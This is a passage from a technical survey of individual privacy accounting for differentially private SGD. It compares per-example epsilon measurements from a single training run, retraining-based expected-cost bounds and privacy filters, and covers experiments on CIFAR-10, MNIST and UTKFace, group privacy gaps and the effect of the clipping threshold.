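Ordinary composition gives 2.3 when no runs are hard and 5.3 when all of them are. A 1% share of hard runs is enough to make the theorem's bound worse than the worst-case bound. The theorem multiplies each privacy loss by p(α−1), about 1,300 here, before exponentiating, so a hard run counts about 10¹⁴ times as much as an easy one in the average for the last step.

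Some of this is unavoidable, because a guarantee for all runs must account for an outcome with a probability of 1% when δ is 10⁻⁵. But the result for one run in a million comes mostly from the looseness of Hölder's inequality. Those runs are rarer than δ, so we could count them as failures, which would keep ε at 2.3 and raise δ only from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The theorem gives a much tighter bound when an example's gradient norm differs little from one run to the next. If the example's privacy losses vary by much less than 1/(p(α−1)), the logarithm of the average exponential is close to the ordinary average. In the example above, a norm that varies between 0.09 and 0.11 after step 20 would hardly affect the bound. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how much gradient norms vary between real training runs.

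### Estimating the average by retraining

No formula gives the distribution of an example's gradient norm at step 500 of a neural network's training. To estimate the averages in the theorem, a researcher has to train the model several times with fresh noise and batches, calculate the example's privacy loss at each step of each run, and average the exponentials.

One direction of the privacy guarantee requires an average over training runs that include the example, so a single set of runs on the full dataset works for every example in it. The other direction requires an average over runs without the example, so a strict calculation needs a separate set of runs for each example studied.

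A small sample of training runs can easily miss the hard ones. In the case where 1% of runs are hard, a sample of 20 would include only easy runs 82% of the time. The researcher would then estimate ε as 2.6, although the theorem's bound with the true average is 5.5.

*Gradients Look Alike* includes a result on how many runs are needed to keep the sampling error small, though the exponent in the printed formula has the opposite sign to the one its proof implies. A finite number is enough because clipping limits the cost of every step. The exponential inside the average for step t therefore lies between 1 and

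exp(p(αₜ−1) · ρ_max),

where ρ_max is the worst-case cost of one step at order αₜ. With p = 3n, the exponent is 3(αₜ−1) times the worst-case RDP total for the whole run at that order. In the 100-step example at order 5.8, the upper limit is about 10¹⁸.

With a range that wide, clipping alone cannot give a practical guarantee. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 times and every run is easy. At 95% confidence, the true share of hard runs could still be 0.3%, for which the theorem gives ε = 5.4. The researcher can justify a value near 2.6 only by assuming that hard runs are practically impossible, or by showing it from some property of the model. Otherwise, a value from a few dozen runs is only an estimate of a bound.

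### Enforcing a budget in every run

Feldman and Zrnic prove a bound that does not require knowing how an example's RDP values are distributed. If the sum of these values stays within a fixed budget B in every possible run, the whole run has RDP value at most B for that example, even though the individual values are random. Ordinary DP-SGD meets this condition only if B is at least the largest possible sum, which is usually the worst-case value. Their algorithm enforces a smaller budget with a privacy filter, which stops using an example before its sum can exceed B.

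This changes training, whereas Yu and colleagues and *Gradients Look Alike* analyse ordinary DP-SGD. The table compares the approaches with the standard analysis.

| Approach | What it holds fixed | What it averages over | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case analysis | The training settings | Noise and batches in all possible runs | Anyone who sees some or all of the models, for any example in any dataset |
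| Output-specific privacy (Yu and colleagues) | One example and one observed trajectory | No other trajectories; δ refers to fresh noise with the observed gradients held fixed | Someone who uses that whole trajectory to judge whether the example was included |
| Expected cost (*Gradients Look Alike*) | One example and one dataset | Noise and batches in all possible runs, with extra weight on costly ones | Anyone who sees some or all of the models, even if they know the rest of that dataset |
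| Enforced budget (Feldman and Zrnic) | A budget set before training | Noise in all possible runs, none of which may exceed the budget | Anyone who sees some or all of the models, for any example in any dataset |

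## Measurements along a single training run

Calculating every example's ε exactly for one observed trajectory requires computing the gradient of every example in the dataset at every step, whereas ordinary DP-SGD computes gradients only for the current batch. Yu and colleagues designed an approximation that needs less computation and used it for what they believe are the first measurements of how much individual ε varies across a dataset under DP-SGD.

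### Keeping a running total for each example

The program stores a recent gradient norm for each training example, along with its RDP total so far at each order α. While training runs as usual, the program does the following:

1. Every K steps, it computes the gradient of every example in the dataset at the current model.
2. It records the norm of each gradient, or C if the norm is larger than C.
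3. It rounds each recorded norm to the nearest multiple of 0.01C, with 0.01C as the minimum.
4. At every step, it looks up the one-step RDP value for the recorded norm and adds it to the example's total, whether or not the example is in the batch.
5. At the end, it converts each total to an ε with δ = 10⁻⁵.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, an epoch (one pass through the data) takes about 12 steps, and the program measures all the norms three times per epoch. An image with a measured norm of 0.347C therefore counts as 0.35C until the next measurement, about four steps later.

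Rounding the norms saves time because software has to evaluate the RDP formula for random batches numerically, at many orders, for each distinct norm. Yu and colleagues timed these calculations for a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run with one measurement per epoch. The 50,000 images produced 10 million norms, and the calculations took more than seven hours on five processor cores. Rounding left only 100 possible norms, which reduced the calculation time to less than three seconds.

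Measuring the norms still takes a lot of computation. DP-SGD computes about one gradient per example per epoch, so measuring every example's norm three times per epoch roughly quadruples the number of gradient calculations. Measuring once every two epochs increases it by only about half.

### From estimates to exact accounting

The resulting ε values are estimates because an example's norm can change between measurements. The running total is too high if the norm has fallen since it was last measured and too low if it has risen. Rounding to the nearest multiple can also lower a norm by up to 0.005C.

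To test the estimates, Yu and colleagues picked 1,000 random examples before training and computed their exact gradient norms at every step. On MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and UTKFace (photographs of faces), the correlation between estimated and exact ε was above 0.99, even when the estimates relied on norms measured only once every two epochs. Correlation would not reveal a consistent bias, such as every estimate being 10% too low. Yu and colleagues also checked the absolute errors, and they describe the estimates as close to the true values.

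An accurate estimate is still not a guarantee. Suppose an image's last recorded gradient norm was 0.2C and the norm has since grown to 0.5C. Ordinary DP-SGD uses the full gradient, but the program counts only the privacy loss for a norm of 0.2C.

Yu and colleagues fix this by clipping an example's gradient to its own recorded norm, instead of to C, whenever the example enters a batch. In the case above, the program would shorten the gradient to 0.2C, so the recorded privacy loss would be correct. If the gradient had shrunk instead, the total would be slightly too high, which is safe. Clipping to the rounded norm also removes the rounding error. An example's limit can rise again at the next measurement, which uses its unclipped gradient.

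Individual clipping had a negligible effect on test accuracy, although it could have harmed learning by limiting the influence of examples whose gradients had grown. With recorded norms updated once per epoch, average accuracy over four runs was 74.0% on CIFAR-10, against 74.1% with ordinary clipping, and 97.17% on MNIST, against 97.26%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Yu and colleagues use ordinary clipping for their main results, but the individually clipped runs gave similar ε values and the same ranking of the groups.

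### How much lower individual ε is

The main experiments cover four tasks, two of which use UTKFace. One predicts a person's gender and the other whether they are under 30.

| Task | Training images | Network | Average batch size | Epochs | Clipping threshold C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | WRN16-4 | 4,096 | 300 | 1 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | ResNet20 | 1,024 | 100 | Median initial gradient norm |
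| UTKFace, gender and age | about 15,000 | ResNet20, pre-trained on ImageNet | 1,024 | 100 | Median initial gradient norm |

All the networks are convolutional image classifiers. For each task, Yu and colleagues chose a worst-case ε and used the Opacus library to find the noise level that achieves it. The reported values leave out the privacy loss from computing the median initial norm on the data. This omission matters little, since a private estimate with ε = 0.1 gave 15.82 for the gender task, close to the true median of 15.73.

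The table below shows the distribution of individual ε for the two larger datasets. The 10% column, for instance, gives the ε that 10% of examples fall below.

| Dataset | 10% | 30% | Median | 70% | 90% | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 4.89 | 6.73 | 7.69 | 7.8 | 5.94 | 7.8 |
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.68 | 0.69 | 2.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest individual ε is 1.0. Yu and colleagues report that about 35% of images reach the worst case of 7.8, though some of these must be slightly below it, since the 70th percentile is 7.69. On MNIST, only about 3% of images reach the worst case. In the gender task, individual ε ranges from 0.1 to 4.5.

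The typical gain on CIFAR-10 is small, with a median ε of 6.73, only 14% below the worst case of 7.8. In the earlier 100-step example, replacing the RDP conversion with the exact calculation lowered the worst-case ε by slightly more, from 5.3 to 4.4. An attacker who sees the whole trajectory and starts at even odds on whether an image was used could reach at most 99.96% confidence at ε = 7.8 and 99.88% at ε = 6.73, so neither limit offers much reassurance. Only a tenth of the images have an ε below 2.71, and even at that value the limit is 94%.

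On MNIST, the same attacker could reach 92% confidence at the worst-case ε of 2.4 but only 61% at the median ε of 0.43.

The contrast is even greater in RDP. Inverting the simple conversion formula gives the median CIFAR-10 image roughly three quarters of the largest possible RDP total, and the median MNIST image about 3.5%. The median CIFAR-10 image must therefore have had a gradient norm near or above the clipping threshold for most of training.

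Yu and colleagues suggest that MNIST examples are better protected because the task is easier, so the loss, which measures the model's error, falls quickly and the gradients shrink with it. The final accuracies fit this explanation, since the CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images. But the two experiments also differ in network, sampling rate, noise level and choice of C, so comparing them can't establish how much of the contrast comes from the images.

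### Why hard examples keep large gradients

In all four tasks, examples with a higher loss at the end of training also had a higher ε, up to the worst-case value. The correlation between ε and the logarithm of the final loss was above 0.9 in each task.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, partly explains this pattern. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the loss is −ln p, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs has a norm between 1−p and √2·(1−p). At p = 0.99, that norm is at most 0.014, and at p = 0.2 it is at least 0.8. The gradient with respect to the parameters is this output gradient multiplied by a matrix that describes how strongly each parameter affects the outputs. An image that the model classifies confidently and correctly therefore usually has a small gradient. But the matrix varies between images, so a deep network's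 loss does not determine the gradient norm exactly, and Yu and colleagues had to measure the relationship.

DP-SGD makes it hard for the model to fit an unusual example. A typical photograph of a ship has a gradient similar to those of many other ships. Their sum is large relative to the noise, so each update improves the model's predictions for all of them. If a ship is mislabelled, the gradients from correctly labelled ships move the model away from predicting the wrong label. The mislabelled example contributes at most C to a noisy sum over thousands of examples, which is too little to make the model memorise it. Its prediction error stays large, its gradient norm stays near the clipping threshold, and its privacy loss keeps growing at close to the maximum rate.

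The examples with the weakest individual bounds tend to be the ones that the model has failed to learn. Their bounds can be weak even though the final model may reveal little about them, because the individual ε assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model and can look for an example's contribution in each update. That contribution can be large even if the final prediction is wrong.

The relationship does not depend entirely on cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with hinge loss, whose gradient with respect to the outputs drops to zero once the correct label's output exceeds the others by a set margin, rather than shrinking gradually as the model improves. Poorly classified examples still had a higher ε. The pattern also held for a simple two-layer convolutional network, and for the original network with C raised to 5 or 10, where the correlations with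 log loss were 0.89 and 0.90.

### Differences between groups

Since ε rises with loss, groups with low accuracy should have weaker individual bounds. Yu and colleagues compared the average ε and test accuracy of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Cats had the lowest accuracy and automobiles the highest, and the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats than for automobiles. The cat average was about 7.3, so the automobile average was about 5.1. The worst-case limit of 7.8 probably narrows the gap, because many cat images have already reached it.

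The two rankings do not match perfectly. Ships had the lowest average ε, although automobiles had the highest accuracy.

Yu and colleagues grouped the UTKFace images by the dataset's race labels and removed a few so that each group had equal numbers of positive and negative labels. In the gender task, the group labelled Asian had the lowest accuracy, and its average ε was 35.1% higher than that of the group labelled Indian, which had the highest accuracy. Group size alone does not explain this result. The Asian group was the smallest, with about 2,000 images, but the Indian group had only about 2,800, far fewer than the White group's 7,000.

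A common remedy for low accuracy in a group is to give its examples more weight in training, but Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the privacy gap. Doubling an example's weight doubles its gradient, which raises its ε unless the gradient is already at the clipping threshold.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, found group differences without calculating an individual ε. They trained hundreds of models on different random subsets of the data and tested how accurately an attacker could tell which examples each model had used. They define a group's risk as the attacker's average advantage over guessing, which is twice the accuracy, minus one. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points.

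| Dataset | Gap without privacy protection | Gap with DP-SGD at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 |

DP-SGD narrowed the gap by roughly a third but did not close it. The Law and Adult datasets are tables of personal records, so the pattern is not limited to images. Yang and colleagues also found that groups contributing more to the gradient faced a higher risk, as individual accounting would predict. But they measured contribution as the norm of a group's summed gradients, divided by the group's size. A group can score highly because its gradients point in similar directions, even if each has a small norm. The result therefore supports the link between gradients and risk but does not directly test the individual ε values.

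### The effect of the clipping threshold

The distribution of individual ε also depends heavily on C. For a given sampling rate, number of steps and δ, the worst-case ε fixes the ratio σ/C. Call this ratio m. At each step, an example's privacy loss depends on its clipped gradient norm divided by σ, which is

min(‖g‖/C, 1)/m.

If an engineer doubles the clipping threshold C and keeps the same worst-case ε, the noise standard deviation σ doubles too. An example whose gradient norm was already below the old threshold keeps the same gradient, so the ratio of its gradient norm to σ halves and its ε falls.

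The drawback of this extra privacy is that the noise is now larger relative to the gradients that the model learns from. Keeping C and doubling σ would have had the same effect on that example's privacy, and would also have lowered the worst-case ε. Raising C instead lets examples with long gradients contribute more, so their ε can stay at the old limit.

Lowering the clipping threshold C brings it closer to the norms of short gradients, so more examples reach the worst case. Heavy clipping also distorts the update, because it shortens the longest gradients the most. If C is so low that every gradient's norm exceeds it at every step, all examples have the worst-case ε, and individual accounting gives no tighter bound.

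Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the clipping threshold C on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet20 of about 200,000 parameters. They set C to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 times the median gradient norm at the start of training. At 0.1 times the median, nearly 70% of examples reached the worst-case ε, compared with about 2% at 1.5 times. Test accuracy was highest with thresholds near the median.

The share of examples with a smaller ε depends on the training settings as well as the dataset. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the 35% of examples at the worst case is partly a result of setting the clipping threshold to C = 1. An image whose gradient norm falls from 20 to 2 during that run gains nothing from individual accounting, because 2 is still above the threshold. Anyone comparing two distributions of ε needs to know each model's clipping threshold, noise level and accuracy.

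Lowering the threshold also widened the gap between groups. When C fell from 1.5 to 0.5 times the median, the average ε rose from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats but only from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships, so the gap grew from 0.6 to 1.9. This is probably because the lower noise helped the model learn ships sooner, so their gradients shrank and partly offset the effect of the lower threshold, while the cats' gradients stayed large.

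Yang and colleagues narrow the gap in attack risk by giving groups with larger contributions a lower threshold. Their version of DP-SGD estimates each group's contribution at every step and adds noise to protect the estimate. On MNIST, this reduced the gap from 3.54 to 2.92 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.6%.

### Larger models and other data

Yu and colleagues' ε distributions come from small image benchmarks, none with more than 60,000 training images. Only the UTKFace models started from pre-trained weights, as most large models do when engineers adapt them to private data. The results therefore give little basis for predicting what share of examples would have a low ε when someone fine-tunes a large language model on data such as private messages.

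*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives some further support for the link between ε and loss. In its analysis of hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, the groups with the smallest average ε also had the smallest average loss, on both training and test data.

In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues calculated a privacy loss for each example in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used a larger convolutional network, ResNet-18, and also tested a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Their formula, from *Gradients Look Alike*, calls for an average over many training runs, but they estimated it from 35 models saved during a single run. They applied the value calculated at each saved model to all the steps since the previous saved model, whereas Yu and colleagues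 apply each measured norm to the steps that follow.

These privacy losses cannot be converted into meaningful ε values for the models. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not clip gradients and trained most of their models without added noise, so they assumed a small noise level to apply the formula. The losses are useful only for ranking examples, and the ranking depends somewhat on the assumed noise. On SVHN, the rank correlation between losses computed with σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.001 was 0.70, but it was 0.99 between even smaller noise levels.

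The ranking did predict how hard it was to remove examples from a trained model. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images by privacy loss and chose five sets of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. For each set, they continued training on the remaining data until the model behaved on that set much like a model never trained on it. Sets with higher privacy losses took longer. The losses also correlated strongly with measures of difficulty that take less compute, including an example's gradient norm at a single point halfway through training. An engineer who only wants to know which examples are most exposed may therefore not need to measure every norm throughout the run, although a single measurement cannot provide a bound.

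## Measurements over repeated training runs

The bound that averages over possible runs depends on how much each example's gradient norm at a given step varies with the noise and batches. A single training run is not enough to measure this variation because it gives only one norm per example at each step. *Gradients Look Alike* estimates it by training the same network repeatedly and measuring a sample of training examples in every run.

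### Costs on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST experiments train LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for 10 epochs, or about 4,700 steps. The CIFAR-10 experiments train ResNet-20 for 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps. Both use batches of 128 images, C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise level gives a worst-case ε of 10, or 1 in some runs.

The plots compare how much privacy an example loses at individual steps, measured as its RDP value at order α = 8 in expectation over the retrained models. Dividing this value by the worst-case value for the same step gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that the individual analysis does not improve on the worst-case bound.

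On MNIST, the average ratio falls during training, mostly late in the run. The ratio varies widely across examples, and for a tail of them the privacy loss per step is orders of magnitude below the worst case. The likely reason, as the single-run measurements suggested, is that the network learns typical digits early and their gradients then shrink.

Smaller gradients late in training can't undo the privacy loss from earlier steps. If an example's gradient norm stays at the clipping threshold for the first tenth of the run, its total RDP at any order is at least a tenth of the worst-case total, even if the later steps add nothing.

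The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. Images that the network classifies correctly have lower privacy losses than those it misclassifies, but the plotted averages all lie between about 0.8 and 1.0 times the worst case.

### From a per-step ratio to ε

A ratio of one thousandth does not mean that ε is a thousand times smaller. It need not even mean that ε is low.

In the CIFAR-10 settings, a worst-case ε of 10 requires a noise level of about σ = 0.73C under the simple conversion from RDP. The table gives the RDP of one step at order 8 for four hypothetical examples, along with the ε that ordinary composition gives if their gradient norms are fixed in advance.

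| Gradient norm | Cost of a step at order 8, relative to the worst case | ε for the run |
|---|---|---|
| C at every step | 1 | 10 |
| 0.9C at every step | 1/700 | 7.6 |
| 0.5C at every step | 1/43,000 | 2.8 |
| C for the first 10% of steps, then 0 | 1/10 on average | 3.7 |

Reducing the gradient norm by a tenth cuts the privacy loss of a step by a factor of 700 but lowers ε only from 10 to 7.6. The example in the last row has a far higher average ratio than the example with gradient norm 0.9C, yet its ε is half as large.

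The jump comes from the last term of the one-step sum for random batches, which at order 8 is q⁸ · exp(28‖g‖²/σ²). This term is about 120 for a gradient of norm C and about 0.006 for one of norm 0.9C. An accountant calculating the worst-case ε would avoid the jump by using an order near 4. At order 8, the worst-case RDP total for the whole run exceeds 50,000, so a ratio at that order compares each example with a baseline that nobody would report.

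Order 8 is also a poor choice for the best-protected examples, because at that order the simple conversion adds about 1.6 to ε, however small the RDP total is.

The same steepness makes the CIFAR-10 averages hard to interpret. At this noise level, an average of 0.8 could mean that a fifth of the images have values near zero and the rest have the maximum. It could also mean that every gradient is 1% shorter than the clipping threshold, in which case hardly any image would have a noticeably lower ε.

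The ratios are good evidence that some examples have shorter gradients than others across repeated runs, and that the difference grows during training. To find out how much lower an example's ε is, a researcher has to add up its privacy loss over the whole run at many Rényi orders, convert each total to an ε, and take the smallest.

### When less noise lowers an individual cost

*Gradients Look Alike* reports that training with less noise sometimes gave disproportionately lower individual privacy loss among the 10% of examples with the smallest privacy loss. This seems to contradict the purpose of adding noise.

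This can happen because noise affects an example's privacy loss in two ways. For a given model, the loss depends on ‖g‖/σ, so halving σ doubles this ratio. But less noise also helps the network learn, and an example's gradient is shorter when the network fits it better. The privacy loss falls if ‖g‖ shrinks by a larger factor than σ does.

Suppose halving σ raises the network's probability for the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's outputs then shrinks about tenfold. If the full gradient shrinks in proportion, ‖g‖/σ falls to a fifth of its previous value, and the privacy loss given by the full-batch formula falls to 1/25.

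An example that the network still fails to learn gets no such benefit, because its gradient stays at the threshold C and halving σ quadruples its privacy loss in the same formula. Reducing the noise can therefore improve privacy for the examples that were already best protected while worsening it for those with the weakest bounds, and it always raises the worst-case ε. The finding does not justify adding less noise when everyone in the dataset must be protected.

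### When the update is an average

For the sum that DP-SGD normally uses, the one-step formula contains only the example's own gradient g. Similar examples in the dataset matter only because they helped to train the model, which may make g shorter. If the dataset contains a hundred similar photographs of a white cat on a sofa, each is safer only to the extent that training on the others has shortened its gradient.

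Similarity enters the formula only in a second analysis in *Gradients Look Alike*, for updates that average the clipped gradients in the batch and then add noise. If a batch has B other examples whose clipped gradients average m, adding the example moves the average by

(g − m)/(B + 1).

An example's effect on the average now depends on the distance between g and m, rather than on the length of g. An example with a long gradient has no effect if g equals m. An example the network has already learned, with g close to zero, still moves the average if the other gradients have a common direction.

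This shift differs from batch to batch. The standard analysis would use only the largest possible shift. The second analysis instead uses what the paper calls sensitivity distributions, which describe how similar the updates from random batches of the two datasets are.

Its main result for one step, Theorem 3.6, compares one random batch from the dataset without the example with α independent random batches from the dataset with it. Let aᵢ be the update from the i-th of these α batches minus the update from the single batch, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise added to the average. After some algebra, the bound for whole-number α is

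ρ ≤ 1/(α−1) · E log E exp(Σ aᵢ·aⱼ / s²),

where the sum covers every pair i < j. The inner average is over the α batches and the outer one over the single batch.

The product aᵢ·aⱼ is large when two batches differ from the single batch in the same direction. If every batch contains the whole dataset, each aᵢ is the same shift, and the bound reduces to the full-batch formula with that shift in place of g. If all the updates are alike, the products and the bound are close to zero.

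### Why batch size matters for averages

Larger batches improve this bound because averages of many gradients vary less. The effect is easiest to see if the two datasets are identical. The output distributions are then identical too, and their true divergence is zero. But the single batch still differs by chance from the other α batches, and the theorem counts this difference as if it revealed something about the example. Jensen's inequality shows that the bound is at least

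αV/(2s²),

where V is the variance of the batch average, summed over all parameters. Doubling the batch size roughly halves V, so it also halves this minimum.

The improvement depends on keeping s fixed. Noise of standard deviation s on an average of B gradients is equivalent to noise of standard deviation sB on their sum, so a larger batch with the same s has more noise relative to any one gradient. If the noise on the sum were fixed, s would be inversely proportional to B, and the minimum would grow with the batch size. The finding therefore does not show that larger batches improve individual privacy in ordinary DP-SGD.

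The minimum also helps explain a negative result. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used the theorem to bound the effect of removing a set of training examples. They averaged 20 estimates for each of several sets and got the same bound for all of them, although some sets consistently took longer than others to remove from the model. They concluded that the bound was probably too loose.

A rough calculation shows how chance variation could hide the differences. Suppose a researcher removes 1,000 of 50,000 examples, and their average gradient lies one standard deviation from that of the rest. The expected update moves by about 2% of a standard deviation, while the average of a batch of 128 varies by about 9%. Because the bound squares these quantities, chance variation contributes about 20 times as much as the removed examples. For a single example among 50,000, the ratio is far larger.

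The order of averaging and adding noise also matters. Many programs add noise to the sum and then divide by the number of examples in the batch, so an extra example changes the width of the noise as well as the average. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the guarantee weaker than the standard analysis of the sum suggests. The guarantee weakens further as the number of parameters grows, because each parameter gives the attacker more evidence about the noise's width. The averaged analysis in *Gradients Look Alike* does not cover such programs, because it assumes that noise of a fixed width is added after averaging.

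### What retraining adds to a single run

Repeated training runs show whether an example's low privacy loss in one run was due to luck, such as a helpful batch coming early. The bound estimated from these runs also covers the final model on its own. This approach requires several complete training runs, whereas the method of Yu and colleagues needs extra gradients but no extra training.

The estimate from repeated runs is also more pessimistic by construction. With p = 3n, the composition theorem weights runs with high privacy loss so heavily that, for a handful of runs, the average at each step is almost the highest privacy loss among them. The total then combines the highest privacy loss at each step, although no single run may have had such high privacy loss throughout. With ten runs at order 8, the RDP total can be far above that of the run with the highest total, but at most log(10)/21,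 or about 0.11, below it.

Repeated and single-run measurements of the same network should therefore give different numbers even if both are accurate. The published experiments also differ in almost every setting.

| | Yu and colleagues | *Gradients Look Alike* |
|---|---|---|
| What the main plots show | ε for the run | Cost of a step at order 8, relative to the worst case |
| Examples measured | All | A sample |
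| MNIST network and epochs | ResNet20, 100 | LeNet-5, 10 |
| CIFAR-10 network and epochs | WRN16-4, 300 | ResNet-20, 200 |
| Batch size, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1,024 and 4,096 | 128 and 128 |
| Worst-case ε, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 2.4 and 7.8 | 10, or 1 in some runs |

Training length alone could change the MNIST results considerably. A digit that the network learns in three epochs has large gradients for 30% of a 10-epoch run but 3% of a 100-epoch run.

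In both sets of experiments, easy examples gain the most, MNIST examples gain more than CIFAR-10 examples, and the typical CIFAR-10 image gains little. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual training run or one network. But both calculations use the same formula for a single step, so their agreement does not independently test whether the resulting bounds are tight.

### Cheaper estimates

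Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues replace the average over runs with a value from one run. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, so runs with high privacy loss no longer get much more weight. Apart from slightly higher orders at some steps, the result is the sum of the privacy losses along one training run, which Yu and colleagues also calculate. This replacement takes much less computation because it leaves out the information that retraining was meant to provide.

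That information may not be essential for ranking examples. The method needs only 35 saved models, whereas the average gradient norm, as Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues computed it, needs 150, one per epoch. They compared the top 600, 1,000 and 2,000 examples under each measure. Those chosen by the privacy formula took longer to remove from the model than those chosen by the average norm, so the formula seems to capture something that the average misses.

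For some simple models, a program can calculate the variation between runs instead of sampling it. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) does this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Each training step is linear in the coefficients, so with Gaussian noise their distribution is Gaussian. In one pass through training, the program can track the mean and covariance of this distribution and record what the method needs for every example, without retraining for any of them.

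Individual differences persisted at all four batch sizes in the paper, from 256 to 2,048. Larger batches gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy when ε was small. But the number of removal steps stayed at 80, so runs with the largest batches also processed eight times as much data during removal as runs with the smallest.

This shortcut does not work for neural networks. Their gradients are not linear in the parameters, so the distribution does not stay Gaussian. Even an approximate covariance matrix would be impractical to store, since a network with 200,000 parameters would need 40 billion entries.

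## Training experiments that drop examples whose privacy budget is spent

An example whose gradients stay small finishes an ordinary DP-SGD run with some of its privacy budget unused. Feldman and Zrnic use a privacy filter to continue training past the point where ordinary DP-SGD would have to stop. Every example has the same budget, and the filter drops each one when it has used its budget up.

Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan introduced privacy filters in 2016 for analysts who see earlier answers before choosing the next query and how much privacy loss to allow for it. Their filter halts the whole analysis before it exceeds a fixed privacy budget. Feldman and Zrnic run a separate filter for each example, so training can drop the examples that have used up their budgets and continue with the rest.

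### How the algorithm spends the leftover privacy

In their version of private gradient descent, every batch contains the whole dataset. The RDP value of a step is then proportional to the squared norm of the clipped gradient, so the program only has to keep one number per example, the sum of its squared clipped norms so far. Call the limit on this sum S. At each step, the program does the following:

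1. It computes the gradient of every example at the current model.
2. It shortens each gradient to a norm of at most C, or to the square root of the example's unspent budget if that is smaller.
3. It sums the shortened gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, divides by the number of examples and updates the model.
4. It adds the square of each shortened norm to that example's sum.

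When an example's sum reaches S, its gradient shrinks to zero and the example no longer affects training. The whole run has an RDP value of at most αS/(2σ²), however long it lasts. (Feldman and Zrnic write the noise as a multiple of C, so their formula has an extra C² in the denominator.) If S = kC², this matches the guarantee for k ordinary full-batch steps, and no example can use up its budget before step k.

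In the earlier 100-step example, with C = 1 and σ = 10, the matching limit is S = 100. An example with gradient norm 1 at every step reaches this limit after 100 steps and drops out. An example whose norm falls from 1 to 0.1 after 20 steps has used only 20.8 by then. The remaining 79.2 would allow another 7,920 steps at norm 0.1.

The formal guarantee is ε = 5.3 for both examples. Without the filter, training would have ended at step 100, and the second example would have had an individual ε of 2.3. With the filter, the model trains for longer, but the second example loses that extra protection if it stays until its budget is used up. A filter therefore allows more training by using privacy budget that would have been left over, and it doesn't give any example better protection than the common budget.

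The privacy guarantee no longer depends on the number of steps, so whoever trains the model has to decide when to stop. Stopping early leaves privacy budget unused, but if training runs too long, few examples remain and the noise outweighs their gradients. Feldman and Zrnic suggest periodically checking how many examples are still active or whether training accuracy has levelled off. Both quantities depend on the data, so each check needs its own noise and uses some of the privacy budget.

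### Why the budget holds

The algorithm relies on the budget theorem introduced earlier (Theorem 3.1 in their paper). The theorem guarantees that if an example's RDP values at order α add up to at most B in every possible run, the whole run has an RDP value of at most B for that example.

Feldman and Zrnic prove it with a quantity similar to the average that limited the likelihood ratio for a single trajectory. For a run without the example, they raise the likelihood ratio of the models so far to the power α and divide it by exp((α−1)R), where R is the example's RDP total so far. This quantity starts at 1 and, by the definition of RDP, does not rise on average at the next step, whatever has happened so far.

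Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. An example is a gambler's fortune in a game whose odds never favour the gambler. The gambler may choose each stake after seeing all earlier results, and may leave at any time, but can't expect to make a profit. In training, the stake corresponds to the RDP value of the next step, which the current model determines before the program draws that step's noise.

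At the end of training, the average of the quantity is still at most 1. Since R never exceeds B, the denominator never exceeds exp((α−1)B), so the average of the numerator is at most exp((α−1)B), which is what an RDP value of B means. The same argument covers the other direction, with the example in the data.

The proof also requires that the decision to drop an example not depend on which other examples are in the dataset. Feldman and Zrnic therefore use individual RDP, which covers all datasets containing the example, rather than per-instance values for one fixed dataset. If photograph B's privacy loss depended on whether photograph A was in the data, removing A could change the step at which B drops out. Whether B was still in training would then reveal something about A, even after A had dropped out. This cannot happen when the update is a sum of gradients, because B's privacy loss then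 depends only on B and the current model.

In the long version of their paper, Feldman and Zrnic also use the theorem to track privacy loss without limiting it. They give each example a filter with a small budget Δ and start a new one whenever it fills up. The models produced before an example's fifth filter overflows have an RDP value of at most 5Δ for that example. This guarantee holds over all possible runs, but only until the fifth filter overflows, at a point that varies between runs.

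### Accuracy on MNIST

Feldman and Zrnic tested the filter by training a small convolutional network on MNIST, with ten runs per setting and δ = 10⁻⁵. They first tuned ordinary full-batch training for accuracy at each ε, then used the same settings with the filter. They checked training accuracy every five steps from step k onwards and stopped where it was highest.

They also repeated the comparison with the clipping threshold set too high, at 1.5 times the tuned value for the two smaller budgets and twice the tuned value for ε = 1. The noise stayed the same, so each ordinary step used more of the privacy budget and they had to run fewer steps. The table gives the average test accuracy.

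| ε | Tuned, ordinary | Tuned, with filter | Threshold too high, ordinary | Threshold too high, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.29% | 93.64% | 84.47% | 92.25% |
| 0.5 | 94.62% | 94.90% | 92.07% | 94.30% |
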